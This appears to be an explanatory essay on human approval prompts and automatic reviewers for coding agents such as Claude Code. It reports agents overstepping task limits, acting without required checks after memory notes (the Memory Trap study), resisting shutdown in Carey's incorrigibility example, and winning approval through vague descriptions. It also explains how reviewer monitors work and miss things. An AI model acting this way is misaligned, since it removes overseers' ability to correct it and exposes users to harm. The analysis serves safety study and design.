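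According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions now start in Auto mode by default on every plan, including Enterprise, where they used to start in Manual mode.

Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do actions that the user's narrower saved rules allow.
2. File edits inside the project also run without review.
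3. The automatic reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer is a language model that first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it processes the same information again, with reasoning before the answer. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

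The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including mass deletion, sending private data elsewhere and disabling logs. A user's request overrides a rule only if it covers the specific action. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

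After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. Prompts that follow a block are rarer and give the user a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic gives no figures on how well users answer these prompts.

### The flagged sessions

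Anthropic also compared manual and automatic review in real use, using a model to grade a sample of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. The users had all agreed to let the company analyse their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the sampled sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

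These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged those 63 and 937 others in manual mode, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged those 63 and 2,562 others in auto mode, it would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally risky. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

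Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. But the agent can work longer without interruption in auto mode. If auto sessions contained more actions, a per-session comparison would understate the reviewer's advantage.

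The grading may also favour auto mode. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A grading model with the same tendency would record some of that harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%.

The experiment with paid testers avoids the selection problem because the reviewer and the testers judged the same commands. The reviewer caught 89%, but the experiment covered only blatant danger. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that the reviewer is better than an ordinary inattentive user at stopping obvious harm. They don't show that it is better than someone who reads carefully, and Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person.

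### When the reviewer lacks the same facts as the agent

An agent often overreaches because it has misunderstood what the user wanted, and a reviewer with the same information may misunderstand it too. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, the three products' automatic reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the task's limits. The researchers then had each reviewer judge its recorded actions again, with and without a statement of those limits.

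| Reviewer | Catch rate, limits unstated | False-refusal rate, limits unstated | Catch rate, limits stated | False-refusal rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

Without the limits, the reviewers blocked forbidden actions no more often than permitted ones. The formula for Δ implies that such a reviewer is never worth consulting on requests of this kind.

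The reason is that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models could not supply the missing rules. With a stronger model, the Codex reviewer missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

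The benchmark deliberately leaves limits out, and 24 actions is a small sample, so these rates do not describe everyday work. But they do show a case where the user can help, because the person who made the request knows whose files they meant. As in the off-switch game, the human has information about U that the machines lack, and a prompt that names the owner of the files would give the user a chance to apply it.

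### Adding a person after the reviewer

In the experiment with paid testers, requiring approval from both the reviewer and the user added almost no benefit. In theory, it could make a careful user's decisions worse.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study people who receive advice from an AI and then choose how much to investigate for themselves. In their example, treating a patient is worth −3 in 60% of cases, 1 in 30% and 3 in 10%. Without advice, investigating is worth the effort, and the resulting decisions have an average value of 0.364. With advice, the AI identifies the 10% who would benefit most. The decision-maker treats those patients and stops investigating the others, because treating them now looks too unpromising to justify the effort of investigating. The average value falls by 17.6%, to 0.300, because the patients who would have benefited slightly go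 untreated. The decision-maker is still better off overall, because the saved effort outweighs this loss.

The theorem rules out this loss when there are only two possibilities, such as a harmful command and a harmless one. The loss can occur with three, for instance if the reviewer detects one kind of harm but not another. A user who trusts the reviewer's approval might then stop looking for the second kind. But a user who already approves every prompt can't lose anything this way, because they weren't checking for either kind.

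### Should people approve each action?

Passi and Singh argue that agents will always need human oversight, because errors can enter whenever an agent turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions. In the biology laboratory, one agent was supposed to average the speeds of a group of flies but used the speed of a single fly instead, and its answer happened to fall within the accepted range. Only a person who knew the proper method and examined the agent's steps could tell that the result was unsound.

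They are equally critical of the way approval prompts usually work. In their view, to intervene usefully, a person must know the system's limits, see what it is doing and be able to control it. Otherwise, the prompt only looks like supervision, and the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. They want developers to provide a few well-chosen points at which to stop and inspect the work, and employers to give enough time, training and authority to the people responsible.

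More than 100 contributors to an international report, which followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, take a similar position. They think people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They favour human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. The report cites guidance from Singapore's government that would require a person's approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

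Neither publication tested whether people judge better at such points. The proposal fits the evidence that attention is limited and that users have information the machines lack, but it needs software that can recognise which actions matter. Under these criteria, deleting another person's files would probably trigger a prompt, but running `python3 setup.py` might not, whatever the script contained.

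## Should an agent that knows its user is not reading stop asking?

An agent may reasonably drop some low-stakes questions when its user isn't reading, but it shouldn't decide alone to skip the check on an action that could do serious harm. Its judgment that asking is useless rests only on its own estimates, which are most likely to be wrong when a check matters most.

### The case for acting alone

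An agent that aims only at the user's good has no reason to ask for approval from a user who always gives it, because each prompt takes time and prevents no harm. In the worked example for Δ, a ten-second prompt lost more than it gained even with the average Anthropic tester, who refuses a few dangerous commands.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a broader case against always deferring to imperfect people. In its model, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The human knows what they value but sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot that always obeys carries out these mistaken orders, while one that learns from all the orders so far can average out the mistakes. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order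 only if the human is perfectly rational. Its eventual advantage is larger when the human is less rational, although it then learns more slowly because more of the orders are wrong.

However, this robot receives every order without penalty and then decides how much weight to give it. The theorem therefore supports asking and discounting the answer. To justify not asking, an agent needs the added assumption that questions are a burden. The robot's advantage also comes from learning about the human's values through the orders. An agent learns nothing about those values from a user who approves everything, so it keeps its initial beliefs.

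Experiments on clarifying questions give the argument some support. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks what the user wants only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden on the user. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When the simulated user could easily correct a finished answer, the agent often calculated that asking first had no benefit. That reasoning doesn't apply when a mistake is hard to correct, as with a deleted folder.

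### When the agent misjudges itself

To act on a low Δ, an agent has to estimate both its own reliability and the user's. It has poor evidence about the user, because a careful user reviewing harmless commands would produce the same long run of approvals as a careless one.

The agent's estimate of its own reliability is a bigger problem. The agent skips the question when it thinks harm is very unlikely, so it doesn't ask about commands it confidently but wrongly considers safe. In the worked example, asking the average tester is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 0.22%. Suppose an agent puts the chance at 0.1% for each of 1,000 commands and runs them all without asking. If it is right about 950 of them but the other 50 each have a 5% chance of harm, the average chance is 0.345%. Leaving the user's time aside, it should have asked about all 1,000, since it can't tell which 50 it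 has misjudged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The models that researchers have tested are often overconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or refer it to a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it referred decisions. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. The models also differed greatly in how sure they had to be before acting. Two acted more often than not once their accuracy passed about 54%, while four others needed more than 90%. These were mostly small or older models, so the figures may not apply to the agents people use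 now.

An agent can also be wrong about what people care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some features of the human's preferences obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A coding agent that ignores who owns a file, for instance, could mistake a user's sensible refusal to delete a colleague's data for noise. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

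In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how deference fails when the robot's model contains an error that the robot doesn't account for. In a simplified version of his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option even if the human orders it to choose the safe one or shut down. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human orders.

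This robot is unsure what the human wants, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the faulty sign. If its programmers hard-code it to obey shutdown instructions, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe option and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. This protection fails again if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the off switch. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is faulty, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it.

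Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period as a safeguard, in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying. This helped the simulated robots whose models left out features. Carey objects that a robot might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one. It would then seem to predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the trial and go on to take the bad action every time. A user who approves everything would create a similar problem, because every approval would match the agent's proposal and the agent would pass without anyone having checked its work.

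These arguments show that an agent is a poor judge of whether it needs checking, but not that an inattentive user is a good check. The human in Carey's argument gives the right orders, and the difficulty is getting the robot to follow them.

### How the agent affects the user's attention

An agent may help cause the inattention that seems to justify bypassing the user. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and the drop was large enough to make Δ slightly negative in the worked example. If the prompts caused that drop, an agent that asks for approval of 50 test runs helps create the inattention it could then cite as a reason not to ask about the deletion that follows.

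In the off-switch game, the robot would gain nothing by wearing people down, because it benefits from good answers. A real agent might gain from it if its training rewarded finished tasks and careless users let it finish more of them. The agent wouldn't have to plan this, because training could favour habits that get quick approval.

The original game has no room for this effect. Overman and Bayati show that it is a special case of their own model in which the human always oversees when asked. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead make the human's attention part of what the agent is responsible for. They set three conditions for an agent that a person can safely shut down:

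- It shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse.
- It works in such a way that shutting it down does no harm on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. An agent that obeys every refusal but has a user who never refuses fails the vigilance condition, and skipping the prompt doesn't fix that. No real agent could meet this condition fully, since even careful people miss things, but it still suggests what an agent should do when it notices that its user has stopped reading. The agent could ask about fewer trivial actions, explain the important ones better, or tell the user that they seem to be approving without looking. It could also move files to a recoverable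 folder instead of deleting them, so that a missed prompt does less damage.

Carey and Everitt also describe an alternative for cases where constant supervision is impractical. The agent stops itself whenever a vigilant person would have stopped it. An agent follows this approach if it drops a dangerous command because its user would probably approve it unread. However, the approach depends on the agent recognising the danger, so it doesn't help when the agent is confident that a dangerous command is safe.

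An agent that stops asking also loses the user's occasional refusals, which tell it more than approvals do.

### Bypassing the user or changing the reviewer

When Δ is low, a designer can send the action to another reviewer, which is very different from an agent deciding to skip review. The designer can test reviewers on commands known to be harmful, while the agent sees only one user's clicks. The designer can also tell users about the change and let them reverse it. Most importantly, the second reviewer's check doesn't depend on how confident the agent is.

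Suppose an agent is almost sure that a command is safe, but the actual chance of harm is 5%. As in the worked example, a harmful command loses 100 points, a good one gains 1, and asking has no other downside. The automatic reviewer in the table catches 83% of harmful commands and wrongly refuses 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic measured on its employees' sessions.

| Who checks the command | Average value | Gain over no check |
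|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4.05 | 0 |
| Average tester | −3.40 | 0.65 |
| Automatic reviewer | 0.10 | 4.15 |
| Rational overseer | 0.95 | 5.00 |

The average tester prevents only a small part of the loss from the agent's overconfidence, while the automatic reviewer prevents most of it. A low Δ is therefore a better argument for changing the reviewer than for removing the check. The 83% comes from a small sample, though. A reviewer may also share the agent's mistake, as happened when Yang and colleagues left limits out of the user's request. In such cases only the user knows what is missing, so the agent still needs to ask them in a way that gets their attention.

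Designers can also impose deference as a rule, so that the agent must wait for an answer whatever it expects that answer to be.

### What the model decides in deployed agents

In many products, the model doesn't choose whether to show a permission prompt. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which operators can adjust for each task or tool. In Claude Code, users can't change the permission mode by asking the model in chat. Anthropic also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including removing certain critical folders and anything covered by a user's own rule to ask. A model that concluded its user wasn't reading would still trigger these prompts, unless it found a way round them.

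The model decides when to ask for clarification. Claude Code has a separate tool for this, and its questions always go to the user. The model also chooses which action to propose and often how to describe it. It could base these decisions on what it believes about the user's attention.

No published experiment appears to have told a language model that its user is careless or not reading and then measured whether it asks less. The closest is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and objected when the agent asked for confirmation, with replies such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent wrote a note for later sessions. The researchers then gave it much higher-stakes simulated tasks, such as changing where a company's payments go, in which it should ask the user or run a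 check first.

Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. One note included the words "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". 93% of the notes were broader than what the user had said, as judged on a five-level scale. Giving the agent the original conversation instead of a note usually had a smaller effect, but still raised the rates to 10–60%.

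The agents also skipped checks they could have run themselves without disturbing the user. An agent trying to save the user's attention would have had good reason to run them, so the agents seem to have learned a general rule to go ahead rather than judged that asking this person wasn't worthwhile. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke failures and tested mostly Claude models. The users in these tasks also explicitly asked for fewer questions, which is different from approving without reading.

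In other experiments, researchers tell models to spare the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users and scored how much attention the models' questions demanded, based on their number, difficulty and usefulness. Telling the models to ask sparingly lowered the attention score by 16%, while a software limit of one to three questions lowered it by 54%. Task scores fell from 49.4 to 47.0 with the instruction and to 44.7 with the limit. Confirmations that company policy required didn't count towards the limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would skip these confirmations to save time.

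Explaining the stakes doesn't reliably produce good decisions either. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told one model that a wrong action was four times as bad as referring the decision to a person, its share of correct choices between acting and referring barely changed, from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model could also reason before answering. With both changes, another model, GPT-5-mini, improved from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training on worked calculations of this trade-off brought the first model to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic of Δ is evidently easy to teach, but the model also needs error rates, which the arithmetic doesn't supply.

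More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. In an example from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), a shopping agent noted that it hadn't been given the user's goal, guessed from its own earlier click that the user wanted grey curtains, and bought them.

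An agent should also treat a busy user differently from a careless one. Someone who is away may answer late but well, so the agent can often wait, but waiting won't help with a user who answers at once without reading. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that can submit a question early, continue work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. The paper also cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, where a short-handed team can adjust the thresholds at which customer-service agents refer cases to a person.

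How an agent describes an action may matter as much as its decision to ask. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved more unsafe requests when the prompt showed them less information, so an agent could get quick approval by giving a vague but truthful description. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues take the details of the action from a separate record of what the agent has done, never from the agent's own account, and check again if the action changes after the user approves it.
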